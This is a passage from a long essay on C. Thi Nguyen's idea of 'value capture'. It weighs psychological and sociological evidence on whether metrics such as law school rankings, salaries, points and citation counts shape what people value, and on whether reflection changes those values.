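The effect size, measured by partial eta squared (where 0 means no effect), was 0.35, compared with 0.04 in the original. For the difference between good, bad and neutral changes, it was 0.20, compared with 0.39 in the original.

These results suggest that people's answers about whether an academic's wish for citations is really hers would depend on what they think of ambition, though this is an extrapolation, since none of the stories in the two studies was about a metric. It is even less clear what people would say about the marathon runner, whose aim most would consider morally neutral. When Lee and Feldman's participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, they attributed fewer neutral changes than bad ones to the true self. But when they rated how true the person was being to himself, neutral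 changes scored higher than bad ones (5.74 versus 5.23).

The original study described the surface self as "the things that he learned from society or others". Participants who thought that a value could be both deeply held and learned from other people therefore had no option that matched their view. The choice was worded as if social origins make a value superficial, an idea Nguyen rejects.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, argue that people's views about the true self also influence what they think someone values, whether they think she is happy, and whether they consider her weak-willed. An observer who admires fitness might therefore say that the woman with the step counter gave in to temptation when she went to dinner, while one who admires loyalty to friends might say that she gave in when she went for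 the walk.

Philosophers and the public also seem to disagree about whether urges or commitments reveal a person's true self. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics discusses Knobe's example of a man called Pierpont, who was attracted to men although his church had taught him to disapprove of homosexuality. Members of the public tended to find his true self in his attraction, while most philosophers would find it in his commitments. Similarly, an academic who is committed to understanding but can't stop checking her citation count would really love citations if urges reveal the self, and understanding if commitments do.

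None of this proves that there is no true self. In *The True Self*, a review of this research, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman treat it as an idea that ordinary people have, but note that some psychologists, such as Carl Rogers, thought the true self was real. The idea can also affect how someone's life goes. In one of their examples, a woman wants both to make a lot of money and to create a beautiful work of art. If she sees only the desire to create art as part of her true self, satisfying it will add to her sense that her life has meaning in a way that making money won't.

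But the experiments give us reason to distrust our sense of which aims are authentic. Someone who feels sure that the runner's aim is authentic and the student's isn't may feel that way only because they think more highly of running than of prestige.

### A value can be one's own and still fit badly

Nguyen can avoid this dispute because he argues that captured values tend to suit people badly. Values serve a person better if they suit her psychology and circumstances, and she knows far more about these than a distant institution does. An institution also needs its metric to mean the same thing everywhere, so it can't adjust the metric to suit her. If she adopts the metric unchanged, she gives up the adjustments she was best placed to make.

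Nguyen compares this with the political theorist Hélène Landemore's defence of democracy. Landemore argues that democracy leads to better laws because citizens know things about their own circumstances, rather than appealing to people's right to govern themselves. Similarly, Nguyen thinks people should help to shape their values because they will end up with better ones, whether or not shaping them is also good in itself.

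Nguyen's examples show that a value with social origins can fit very well. The writer Jane Jacobs described how people in crowded cities have learned to protect each other's privacy by avoiding needless eye contact and keeping out of nearby conversations. Eager friendliness suits a small town better, because residents meet far fewer people there. Improvising comedians have learned over years of performances to accept every suggestion and build on it. Nguyen notes that the same rule would be strange for analytic philosophers, whose tradition he describes as a long experiment in harsh criticism.

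So the student may want the top-ranked school wholeheartedly, know exactly how the magazine calculates its list, and have chosen to care about it. Nguyen can grant all this and still say the student is worse off if a smaller school would have suited her better, because a value can be a person's own and still suit her badly.

Nguyen thinks the benefits of acting together can justify values that fit no particular place very well. Countries may need a single precise target, for example, to reduce carbon emissions or increase vaccination rates. He sees much less to gain from everyone sharing a standard for fitness or music. He calls this approach "value federalism", because it sets some values for everyone and leaves others to communities or individuals, as a federal system does with laws.

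*Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?* objects that Nguyen shows at most a loose correlation between the scale of a metric and whether it does more good than harm. This is a fair criticism if we want to know about a particular person, since a widely used metric can still suit some people perfectly, as the four-hour marathon may suit the runner. The wholehearted capitalist is a harder case for Nguyen, because the man is energetic and enjoys his work, and Millgram's account treats both as signs of a good fit. Nguyen could answer that other values might suit the capitalist even better and that he will never find out, because he ignores anything unprofitable. But most people with a settled devotion, including violinists and parents, have also stopped looking for alternatives.

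To show that a metric fits someone badly, we therefore need evidence from that person's own life. The student's boredom would count, especially if she remembers enjoying the day she spent at the smaller school. A walker's sore knees would also count, as would her friends no longer asking her to dinner.

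## What people say they want in settings that run on scores

The student bored at the top-ranked law school is imaginary, but sociologists have interviewed real applicants and deans about the same rankings. Law schools are a good place to look for aims shaped by metrics because *US News & World Report* has ranked them every year since 1990, and for most of that time no other list was nearly as influential.

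### What law school applicants said

Sauder and Espeland (2007), in *Fear of Falling*, relied mainly on 140 long interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff. They also spoke to 92 applicants at an admissions fair, for only three to five minutes each, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much various sources influenced where they would apply and enrol. Rankings averaged 3.22, other guidebooks 3.01, friends and acquaintances 2.35, parents 2.18, and academic advisers 1.57.

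Most of these applicants don't sound obsessed with rankings. Rankings came first, but only a little above the middle of the scale and not far ahead of guidebooks. When the interviewers asked which materials they had consulted or planned to consult, 42 applicants named *US News* and 20 said they had used nothing.

Sauder and Espeland reanalysed 37 in-depth interviews, from an earlier project, with students at one top-tier school. More than 70% of the students put the school's rank among their top three reasons for choosing it. But they had all got into a highly ranked school and were explaining a choice they had already made.

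The sociologists also looked at what applicants did, using a statistical model that follows each school over several years so that its lasting qualities can't account for the result. Within the top 50, a school that rose by one place received about 19 more applications. The share of accepted students who enrolled rose by only 0.2%, so a jump of ten places would add about 2%. But the model measures the effect of changes in rank, and a school's general standing could matter much more. *Do Rankings Matter?*, which uses data from 1996 to 2003, also finds significant effects on applicants' decisions and on schools' admissions decisions.

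Applicants also say they want things that the ranking doesn't measure. *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, the AAUP's review of Espeland and Sauder's later book *Engines of Anxiety*, reports that students named four such things among the most important influences on their choice: teaching quality, accessible teachers, small first-year classes and tuition. An applicant might sincerely say she wants good teaching and then assume that the school ranked 12th must have better teaching than the one ranked 30th, which would be application capture. Or she might know that the ranking doesn't measure teaching, and have decided to accept worse teaching for a better job.

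### Rank as a route to a job

Nguyen reads *Engines of Anxiety* as showing that a majority of students cared directly about rank. But in the 2007 report's 37 reanalysed interviews, students said that one of their main reasons for following the rankings was that they expected rank to affect their job prospects. A person interviewed in Quartz's *How rankings hurt law schools—and their students* similarly says that anyone who wants to work at a big law firm needs to go to a higher-ranked school.

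Sauder and Espeland cite a survey of 221 representatives of law firms, of whom 72.1% said that rankings affected their perception of law schools. Only the performance of recent graduates at the firm had a higher figure, at 77.9%. The report also cites an argument that a ranking can be useful even if it measures nothing. If employers recruit at the schools near the top, and ambitious students enrol there because employers do, each side has a reason to follow the ranking.

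The administrators disagreed about how closely employers look at rankings. One dean said a firm that hires from Michigan doesn't care whether Michigan is third or sixth this year. A former hiring partner said rank tended to determine whether his firm seriously considered a school's graduates. Rank seemed to matter most to firms in other regions that didn't know the school.

An applicant who cares about rank only because of jobs should therefore pay attention to large gaps and mostly ignore small ones, especially if she plans to work near the school. Many administrators complained that applicants instead treat tiny differences in rank as real differences in quality. One described people who belonged at his school, given their interests, but chose another because it was ranked 32nd. If such an applicant wrongly believes that law firms care about these differences, she would presumably change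 her mind once she saw the evidence. Her choice looks like value capture only if she would still want the 32nd-ranked school after learning that no employer cared.

A rating of how influential the rankings are can't tell us whether she would.

The better evidence that people care about rank for its own sake comes from people with less to gain from it. One of Sauder and Espeland's respondents visited an elite school that had slipped several places and found everyone there in a panic because the alumni were. Many of those alumni must have found their first jobs long ago. At other schools, professors left after a fall in the rankings because they thought they were better than the school's new rank. According to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, *Engines of Anxiety* finds that applicants internalize rankings as expressions of their own abilities. A person who thinks this way would be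 hurt by a low rank even if she already had a job offer.

But even the alumni had some material reason to worry, since they thought a fall in rank reduced the value of their degrees.

### The schools that withdrew

In November 2022, Yale Law School announced it would stop taking part in the *US News* ranking, which had placed it first every year. Its dean, Heather Gerken, called the rankings "profoundly flawed". Deans had felt this way for a long time. One dean in Sauder and Espeland's book had compared the rankings to a cockroach infestation, according to Good Authority. Harvard withdrew on the same day, and dozens of other schools followed over the next few months.

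The magazine ranked them all anyway, using public data. It also changed its formula to give more weight to graduates' employment and their success in the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The new list came out in 2023, with Yale still first but now tied with Stanford.

The withdrawals show that people who have benefited greatly from a metric can publicly reject it. They provide little evidence about applicants, who could still consult a complete list. Yale also had less to lose than most schools, because most applicants would know about it without a magazine.

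A dean at the other end of the list had rejected the ranking years earlier. He told Sauder and Espeland that he was proud his school was in the bottom quartile, because it took chances on students and sent them into public service. He said he would be nervous that the school was doing something wrong if it ever rose out of the fourth tier. His attitude is admirable, but he was still using the ranking to check whether his school was keeping to its mission, and he took a low rank as a sign that it was.

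Competition between rankings may weaken their influence more than protest does. Sauder and Espeland also interviewed 30 administrators at business schools, which have five or six influential rankings. These administrators reported many of the same problems as the law schools, including attempts to game the lists. But they said small changes in rank mattered less, and disagreement between the lists made outsiders somewhat more sceptical. An applicant who sees the same school ranked 8th on one list and 19th on another has reason to ask what each list measures.

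### What changes during law school

Applicants may arrive with aims they picked up elsewhere, so researchers need to ask the same people more than once to find out whether a setting changes their aims. Sheldon and Krieger (2004), in *Does Legal Education Have Undermining Effects on Law Students?*, did this with law students, starting at the beginning of their studies.

They used a distinction psychologists draw between intrinsic goals, such as personal growth, close relationships and helping the community, and extrinsic goals, such as wealth, fame and image. They also measured the students' motivation, which is intrinsic when people do something because they find it interesting or enjoyable. The students began law school happier than a comparison group of undergraduates, but by the end of the first year their well-being and intrinsic motivation had fallen sharply. Students whose well-being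 fell also tended to care more about appearance than before and less about community service. The declines lasted through the second and third years, and the main first-year effects also appeared among students at another law school.

The result about grades is the most interesting for value capture. The law students with the most intrinsic motivation, those who most enjoyed the law for its own sake, got the highest grades. High grades then predicted a shift in career preferences, away from service and towards lucrative, high-stress work.

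High grades could change a student's values, but they also bring better job offers, which could change her choice even if her values stay the same. A student who came to law school to help tenants fight evictions might rank near the top of her class and begin to think that top students belong at famous firms. Or she might have preferred tenants' rights work to a modest job at an unknown firm, and changed her mind once she could earn a very large salary instead.

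The shift in values also differs from value capture. Caring more about appearance isn't the same as wanting a higher rank, and nobody scores law students on how they look. Age and debt may also have played a part, since the students were a year older and many probably owed more. The study does show that what people say they value can change within a year or so of entering a competitive setting. That makes it harder to use a person's considered goals as a fixed standard for judging her behaviour, because she may state different goals in May than she did in September.

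Lawrence Krieger's *Human Nature as a New Guiding Philosophy for Legal Education* (2008) later connected these findings more directly to metrics, including a focus on grades, earnings and rankings among the practical effects of extrinsic values. Krieger thinks high grades and high pay are fine as preferences and do harm only when they become dominant values that determine what a person does and crowd out more satisfying activities. Nguyen draws a similar distinction between taking a ranking into account and being captured by it.

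Krieger also gives the example of a busy attorney who strongly values her family but regularly misses dinner with them. A questionnaire about values would record her as having intrinsic goals. Her values may not be shaped by any metric, since she may know that she is failing by her own standard. But the questionnaire would give the same result for a lawyer who thinks she is a good mother because she meets a weekly target for hours at home.

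A second study by Sheldon and Krieger, published in 2007, suggests that the setting makes a difference. They followed law students for three years and asked how much they felt their teachers supported their autonomy, by taking their perspective, giving them meaningful choices and explaining any rules they imposed. According to Krieger's summary, students who felt more supported were happier, got better grades, did better on the bar exam and had more internal motivation when they looked for a job. The support seems to have worked indirectly, by helping to meet basic psychological needs such as feeling competent and close to other people.

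Law students don't generally say they went to law school for money or prestige. *Why Motivations Matter Revisited*, from the Law School Survey of Student Engagement (LSSSE), uses a 2010 survey with 4,626 respondents at 22 law schools. First-year students gave the most importance to a challenging and rewarding career and to their academic development, and much less to contributing to the public good.

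Metrics could still shape these answers, even though they sound free of them. "Rewarding" could refer to the work or to the salary, and a student could judge her academic development by her class rank. Comparing only the labels in the two surveys could also wrongly suggest that they contradict each other. LSSSE counts contributing to the public good as an extrinsic motive because it is directed outward, while Sheldon and Krieger would count it as intrinsic.

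### American freshmen since the 1960s

The American Freshman survey, which the University of California, Los Angeles, has run for most of its history, provides a much longer series, starting in 1966. It asks new university students how important various goals are to them personally. In the late 1960s, more than 80% said that developing a meaningful philosophy of life was essential or very important, and fewer than half said the same about being very well off financially. The order had reversed by the 1980s. In the late 2010s, more than 80% gave that rating to being very well off, and roughly half gave it to developing a philosophy of life.

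This striking change is in the direction one would expect if people were coming to value what they can count. The students were also describing their goals in life, which are closer to reflective preferences than a record of their purchases would be.

Wealth is only partly a metric, however. A bank balance is a number that means the same thing for everyone, and some people treat it as a score. But money, unlike a step count, also pays for rent, medicine and time off. A student who wants to be "very well off" may want more money than her neighbour, or just enough to stop worrying about the electricity bill. University also became far more expensive over these decades, and students who expect to graduate with large debts have a good reason to care about money whatever else they value. More people from poorer families went to university too, and they may have cared about money all along.

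A student can also rate both objectives as essential, so a fall in the share who want a philosophy of life doesn't mean that the rest have replaced that goal with making money. Some of them may already have a philosophy of life, or may find the phrase pompous.

The survey is good evidence that stated goals can change greatly from one generation to the next, but weaker evidence that metrics caused the change. To judge whether they did, it would help to know how many of these students would stop wanting more money once they could afford the life they had in mind.

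### Metrics as other people's goals

Survey results are very different when respondents have to choose. Populace, an American think tank, surveyed more than 5,000 Americans for its Success Index, published in 2019. One question offered two definitions of a successful person. In the first, she has followed her own interests and talents to become the best she can be at what she cares about most. In the second, she is rich, has a high-profile career or is well known. About 97% chose the first for themselves, and about 92% thought most other people would choose the second.

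The index also used conjoint analysis, a less direct method in which respondents repeatedly choose between bundles of goals instead of rating goals one at a time. They might decide, for instance, whether a person with a high income and few friends is more successful than one with a modest income and work she enjoys. A single choice reveals little because the bundles differ in several ways at once, but researchers can use many choices to estimate how much weight each attribute carries. Respondents can't call everything essential, as the freshmen can, and it is harder for them to see which answer would look best.

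Academics show a similar gap. *Why we publish where we do* (Niles et al., 2020) surveyed 338 faculty members at 55 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. Respondents said that when they chose a journal, they cared most about its readership, but they thought their peers cared most about prestige and related metrics such as the impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

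If everyone describes their own values accurately, then nearly everyone is wrong about what other people value. This could easily happen, because people announce their promotions and their papers in famous journals but seldom mention a pleasant afternoon spent working out why an old result was true. An academic who hears only the announcements will think her colleagues care about little else. On this reading, most people's considered values are not captured, and they would be relieved to learn how many others share them.

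Another possible explanation is that people give the answer that makes them look good. Few people want to tell a researcher that success means being rich and well known. Market researchers sometimes ask what "most people" would do because respondents may reveal their own motives when they think they are describing someone else's. If that happened here, the 92% would be a better guide to what people want than the 97%. Conjoint analysis reduces this problem but can't eliminate it for people who want to believe the flattering answer about themselves.

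The academic survey helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Respondents without tenure, who still had to satisfy a promotion committee, were more likely than older and tenured respondents to value prestige and metrics when choosing a journal. If untenured academics were willing to admit that they cared about prestige, shame can't explain everything. The pattern also looks like a response to incentives, since an academic whose values had been captured by metrics would presumably keep chasing prestige after getting tenure. But the older academics may have formed their habits before metrics became so common, in which case their younger colleagues won't necessarily care less about metrics as they age.

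Both surveys are also compatible with widespread application capture. In the Populace survey, the popular definition of success is becoming the best one can be at something, which requires some way to tell how good one is. A violinist might listen to recordings of herself, while a novelist might look at her sales. The academics who said they cared about readership may have been thinking of particular readers or of download counts.

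These findings should also make us more careful with claims about what other people value. In the interview excerpted by Daily Nous, Nguyen says that almost everyone leaves graduate school in philosophy asking how their best publication and their job rank. He was describing himself too, and he may be right about the others. But academics tend to believe this sort of thing about their peers, who would probably say that they care about ideas and that everyone else is obsessed with rank.

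Much of the evidence about law schools has the same weakness. Most of Sauder and Espeland's interviews were with administrators, many of whom disliked the rankings and said they paid attention only because others did. Deans blamed applicants, alumni and university presidents, and one said he would like to ignore the rankings but worked for a president who wouldn't let him. Applicants pointed to employers. Some administrators who had worked in law firms said that the firms hardly looked at the rankings.

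### Chasing a score that one would abolish

People can be stuck in this position even if they understand each other perfectly. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment about TikTok and Instagram with more than a thousand American college students. The researchers asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks, and they carried out some of the choices to encourage honest answers.

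Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if the other students stayed on the platform. But when the researchers asked about deactivating the other students' accounts as well as their own, users were willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. A large share of active users would have preferred a world without the platform they were using, which the first question alone would not have shown. They stayed partly because leaving alone meant missing out on what everyone else was doing.

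The study was about using the apps, and its participants weren't asked to put a value on followers or likes. But the same reasoning applies to scores, arguably more strongly, because one person can rise in a ranking only if someone else falls.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law school applicant would gain 2 units of satisfaction from attending a school that suits her instead of the highest-ranked one that admits her. She loses 3 units in the competition for jobs if she alone ignores the ranking, but nobody loses any if everyone ignores it.

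| What happens | Result for her |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows the ranking, including her | 0 |
| She alone ignores it | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Everyone ignores it | 2 |

She will follow the ranking, because 0 is better than −1, but she would be glad if the magazine stopped publishing it. Someone who saw only her applications would wrongly conclude that she valued rank. She has thought about the matter and her values are her own, even though she chases the score.

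Surveys could more often ask whether people would abolish the metric for everyone if they could. An applicant who feels trapped by school rankings would say yes. Someone who wants to attend the top-ranked school for its own sake should be reluctant, since without a ranking there would be no top-ranked school. A marathon runner would want races to still be timed.

The question would still misclassify some people. An applicant who cares only about rank might vote to abolish a list she expects to do badly on. An academic might vote to get rid of the impact factor because she has always believed in understanding, and then check how many people have cited her last paper.

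## What happens to money and status goals when people reflect

The surveys of applicants, freshmen and academics recorded what people said they wanted, but not whether thinking about it had changed their answers. To find that out, researchers have to get people to think about their goals and then see what they say or do. Psychologists and economists have run experiments roughly like this with money, fame, points and chocolates. These experiments didn't measure interest in a higher rank or a longer streak, so applying their results to metrics takes some extrapolation.

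### Rating goals a second time

*In Search of the Organismic Valuing Process* (Sheldon, Arndt and Houser-Marko, 2003) reports three studies in which people rated various goals, then rated them again minutes to weeks later. People tended to shift towards intrinsic goals, such as close relationships, and away from extrinsic ones, such as money and fame. The title refers to Carl Rogers's idea that people can sense what is good for them and will move towards it if nothing gets in the way.

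This result is encouraging for defenders of reflection, because nobody told the participants which way to change their ratings. But people who see the same list again may notice how their first answers looked, and they can rate a goal twice without thinking hard about it.

Kasser, Rosenblum and colleagues (2013), in *Changes in materialism, changes in psychological well-being*, found a similar shift over a much longer period. They asked 118 Americans about their goals at 18 and again at 30. On average, participants valued financial success less, relative to their other goals, at 30 than at 18. The two questionnaires differed, though, and a 30-year-old with a salary may simply find money less urgent than a teenager does.

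Those who moved away from financial goals also tended to have better mental health at 30 than their earlier answers would have predicted. On Millgram's account of practical induction, that kind of experience should teach people to care less about money. But the researchers found signs that feeling better also makes people less materialistic. Experience can also strengthen financial goals. When Iceland's economy collapsed, many of the Icelanders in another of their studies became more focused on money.

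### Imagining one's own death

People who have nearly died often report that wealth and possessions have come to seem empty. Cozzolino, Staples and colleagues (2004), in *Greed, Death, and Values*, tried to give psychology students a mild version of this experience. The students first rated the importance of 15 extrinsic goals, about money, fame and beauty, and 15 intrinsic goals, about self-acceptance, friendship and community. The difference between the two sets of ratings measured how extrinsic each student's values were.

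In the first experiment, half of the 48 students read a story in which they woke up trapped in a burning apartment on the 20th floor. They then wrote about how they felt, how they would handle their last moments, the life they had led, and how their family would react. The other half read about a pleasant day of sightseeing and answered similar questions. Afterwards, every student came across a flyer for a seemingly unrelated raffle for a $100 gift certificate, with an envelope of 20 tickets attached. Students could take as many as they liked and leave the rest for later participants.

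Students with more extrinsic values took more tickets after the pleasant story, but their values made no difference after the fire story. For a student one standard deviation more extrinsic than average, the fire story reduced the number of tickets taken by about 2.6.

Reading about the fire might have led people to take fewer tickets just by upsetting them. In the second experiment, all 56 students read about it, then some answered questions about their lives and others about such things as the story's typography. Highly extrinsic students took about three fewer tickets if they had answered the questions about their lives, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. So thinking about their lives seems to have had an effect beyond the shock of the story.

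The third experiment, with 90 students, compared imagining the fire with answering a more general prompt that psychologists often use, which asks people to describe their thoughts and feelings about their own death. Highly extrinsic students took about 3.5 fewer tickets after imagining the fire than after the general prompt. Students who imagined the fire devoted 45% of what they wrote to their lives, regrets and other people. Those who got the general prompt devoted 19% to these topics and wrote more about pain, religion and death as a concept.

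Both groups had spent a few minutes thinking about their own deaths, but they treated later participants quite differently. This is a small demonstration that what someone would want on reflection depends on how they are told to reflect.

The experiments used small groups of students, mostly women, all from the same university. Cozzolino and colleagues also left out 47 students who took no tickets, because some may have misunderstood the flyer. They found no sign that students' values or the exercise they did affected whether they took none. The biggest weakness is that they measured values only before the exercise, so a student who took fewer tickets may have cared less about money, felt kinder towards strangers, or been too shaken to think about a raffle. The least extrinsic students also took slightly more tickets after the fire exercise in all three experiments. None of these increases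 was statistically significant, but they fit poorly with the idea that the exercise brings out people's better values.

### The trouble with replication

The general prompt comes from research on terror management theory. According to this theory, people protect themselves from the fear of death by holding on to their culture's standards of worth. In a rich country, one of those standards is wealth. In 2000, Kasser and Sheldon found that people who wrote about their own death expected to be richer in the future and to spend more on pleasure than people who wrote about something else.

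This research has replicated badly. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated a classic terror management experiment in 17 laboratories, with about 1,550 participants after exclusions. In the original, thinking about their own death strengthened Americans' preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticized it. Klein and colleagues found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratories. Some terror management researchers objected that the project had departed from its plan and included laboratories with too few participants.

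*Many Labs 4* tested opinions about critics of America and didn't use the burning apartment story, so it tells us little about whether that story reduces greed. It does cast doubt on the claim that thinking about death in general makes people greedier. The evidence for that claim in *Greed, Death, and Values* was already weak. Cozzolino and colleagues describe their prediction as confirmed, but the link between extrinsic values and tickets was not significantly stronger after the general death prompt than after a question about favourite music.

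### Courses that discourage materialism

A few minutes of imagination might have only a brief effect. To test whether a longer intervention would have lasting effects, Kasser and colleagues invited American families, recruited mainly through suburban churches, to a course on money. They analysed data from 71 adolescents aged 10 to 17, most of them from comfortable families. They had randomly assigned 36 of them to attend three three-hour sessions with a parent, about a month apart. The other 35 received occasional emails.

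The sessions covered the difference between needs and wants, the influence of advertising, and how to plan spending around one's values. Between sessions, families tracked their spending, kept a diary of the advertisements they saw, and interviewed people who were good at sharing and saving. The researchers measured materialism by asking the adolescents how important financial success was compared with other goals, how much they agreed with statements about wanting money and nice things, and how much of an imaginary $100 gift they would spend on "stuff I want".

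About ten months after the course, the adolescents who attended had become less materialistic relative to the comparison group. Among those who began with the most materialistic goals, self-esteem rose in the course group and fell in the comparison group. The course had no significant effect on life satisfaction or anxiety.

The effect on materialism was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the adolescents' ages (*p* = .12). They also seem to have standardized the materialism scores separately at each stage, which sets the sample's average to zero every time, so a fall in one group has to appear alongside a rise in the other. The scores therefore can't show whether the course made anyone less materialistic or only kept them from becoming more so, as adolescents often do.

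Kasser and colleagues note that their volunteers could easily tell what the instructor thought of materialism and may have answered accordingly. They consider it a more serious problem that the comparison group got almost no attention. Nine hours of talking with a parent and other families might change a teenager's answers whatever they talked about.

A later trial dealt with that problem. *Goals for Good* (Parker, Kasser and colleagues, 2020) tested a three-session course for employed people aged 18 to 30 in Britain, Italy and Hungary. Participants chose personal goals based on activities such as learning, giving and taking notice of the world, then adjusted them to benefit other people or the planet. One man decided to serve cocktails in care homes, according to CUSP's *Values and goals*. The comparison group instead took a course on strategies for achieving any goal.

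Participants in the main course had less materialistic goals by the end, and the change was still there two months later. The comparison group didn't change. But the course had no significant effect on materialistic values, which Parker and colleagues measured separately. This may be because people changed what they planned to do without changing how they judged a successful life.

Courses about values can also have unintended effects. Russo tested a programme to encourage helpfulness among 140 Italian high-school students during the pandemic. One task was to persuade someone else to act for the good of others. Compared with other students, those who took part gave more importance to tradition, conformity and security. They didn't come to place more importance on benevolence or on the welfare of everyone.

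All these courses were designed to move people in a particular direction. Khalil, Mansour and Biltagy (2025), in *Behaviorally-informed policies to reduce materialism among youth in Egypt*, likewise tested whether exercises in self-esteem, gratitude and empathy could make young people less materialistic. That design is reasonable for reducing materialism, but a researcher who wanted to learn what people would conclude for themselves would need a course that also gave the best case for wanting to be rich.

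### Working for points

Other experiments examine how people behave when their work earns them a number, which then determines their reward. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee, 2003) uses "medium" for something like points, which have no value in themselves but can be exchanged for something people want.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarizes an experiment in which students could work for six minutes to earn a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to earn a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task. A second group could earn 60 points for the six-minute task or 100 points for the seven-minute task. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same for both groups, but more than half of the second group chose the longer task and got pistachio.

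Hsee's explanation is that points create an illusion of advantage, since 100 looks much better than 60. They can make an uncertain reward look certain. Someone guaranteed 500 points for her work may feel she has already earned something, even if the points buy only a lottery ticket. Points can also hide diminishing returns to effort. A traveller who gets a thousand miles for every flight may not notice that the tenth thousand gets her nothing she wants.

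The points affected which option these students thought was better, even though they would presumably have said they were working for ice cream if asked. This makes the experiment a small-scale version of application capture. The students had not been captured by points in Nguyen's sense, because a choice about ice cream is too brief for that.

Hsieh (2013), in *Means versus Ends*, found that whether it helps to remind people of the final reward depends on the person. Consumers who believe that things can change paid more attention to reward points than those who believe that things are fixed, and points still influenced them after an advertisement encouraged them to focus on the final reward. Those who believe that things are fixed usually took little notice of points, but began to when an advertisement emphasized them. Seeing an advertisement is a weak form of reflection, but in this experiment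 advertisements were better at creating an interest in points than at removing one.

### More chocolate than anyone can eat

Hsee and other researchers later asked whether people earn more than they need. This is hard to judge in ordinary life, because someone who works long hours may be saving for retirement or for her children. According to Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*, they therefore designed an experiment that removed those reasons for earning more, which they reported in *Overearning* (2013).

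*High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which participants sat at a computer with headphones on for five minutes. They could relax and listen to music or press a key to hear an unpleasant noise instead. One group earned a chocolate for every 20 times they heard the noise, and another group earned one for every 120. They could not eat any of the chocolate until a second five-minute period.

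The high earners predicted they would eat 3.75 chocolates on average. According to HuffPost, they earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. At 20 noises per chocolate, they listened to the noise about 130 times for chocolates they didn't eat. The low earners listened for about as long, although they earned chocolates at a sixth of the rate. The researchers concluded that people tend to work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

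Like the ice cream example, this experiment shows people chasing numbers, but it also provides some of the best evidence that reflection can curb this. In the abstract, which Bownds (2013) quotes, the researchers report that they could disrupt the pointless accumulation, and make people happier, by prompting them to consider the consequences of their earnings or by limiting how much they could earn.

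Little reflection was needed here, because nobody wanted uneaten chocolates for their own sake. The participants already knew roughly how many they could eat and only had to remember it while they worked. A walker who finishes her ten thousand steps out of habit may likewise only need to remember something she already knows. But if she loves completing the count, she could think carefully about the consequences and still go out to finish it.

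### Giving reasons

A common way to reflect is to list one's reasons. Nguyen suspected that metrics have an advantage here because they are easy to defend. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler tested whether listing reasons can make people's judgments worse. College students tasted five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to very bad. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others answered questions about something else. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at .55 among those who gave no reasons and at .11 among those who gave reasons.

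Wilson and Schooler thought that people who look for reasons settle on ones that are plausible and easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumpiness, and then adjust their opinion to fit. A student comparing law schools might do the same with rank, the easiest reason to state.

This experiment is odd evidence against metrics, however, because it judged students' preferences by how well they matched a magazine's ranking. A student who liked the jam that came last wasn't necessarily wrong about what she liked. A 1993 experiment by Wilson and other colleagues avoids this problem by measuring how satisfied people later were with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had to analyse their reasons first were more likely to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, these students were less happy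 with their choice than the others.

Neither experiment shows that thinking always makes choices worse. The students had only a few minutes, and most probably knew little about jam or painting. Someone choosing a career can revise her reasons over several months and visit people who do the job. But if she has to explain her choice to a committee every few weeks, the experiments suggest she may come to prefer whichever option is easiest to explain.

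People can also give sincere reasons for views they never expressed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with several moral statements. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a trick clipboard had reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so a person who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have rejected it. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

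Some participants may have noticed the trick and been too polite to mention it, and others may never have had a firm opinion. But in later work on political attitudes, Strandberg and others found that a similar trick could change people's answers a week later, and that the change was considerably larger when people had given arguments for the false answer. So an interviewer who asks an academic to explain why she values citations may strengthen the value he is trying to investigate, and the same would presumably happen if he asked about understanding.

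### Choosing something other than happiness

Many arguments about money and status assume that people would stop pursuing them if they learned that neither brings happiness. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones, 2012) tested part of this assumption by giving people pairs of hypothetical options and asking which they would choose and which would make them happier. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about six.

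People usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, but there were systematic exceptions. Someone might say, for example, that one job would make her happier but that she would take the other. Benjamin and colleagues also asked how the options would affect other parts of people's lives. Several of these helped explain the choices even after accounting for expected happiness, including a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status.

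A parent who takes the better-paid job so that her children can go to university is putting their education ahead of her own happiness, not misjudging what would make her happy. People also give up happiness for status, which suggests that some who care about it would still care after reading all the research on what makes people happy.

These answers were about imaginary jobs, though, and people may have adjusted their ratings of status or purpose to justify a choice they had already made. They also had little time to think about why their answers to the two questions differed. If they had talked it over for an hour, some might have decided that they should take the job with more sleep.

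### From minutes to ideal reflection

None of these experiments creates the conditions that philosophers mean by ideal reflection. Brandt's test, for example, lets only facts and logic influence people. The burning apartment experiment induces fear and provides no facts about money. The courses for adolescents and young workers did teach facts, but an instructor also endorsed some goals over others. Brandt could reasonably say that neither tested his theory.

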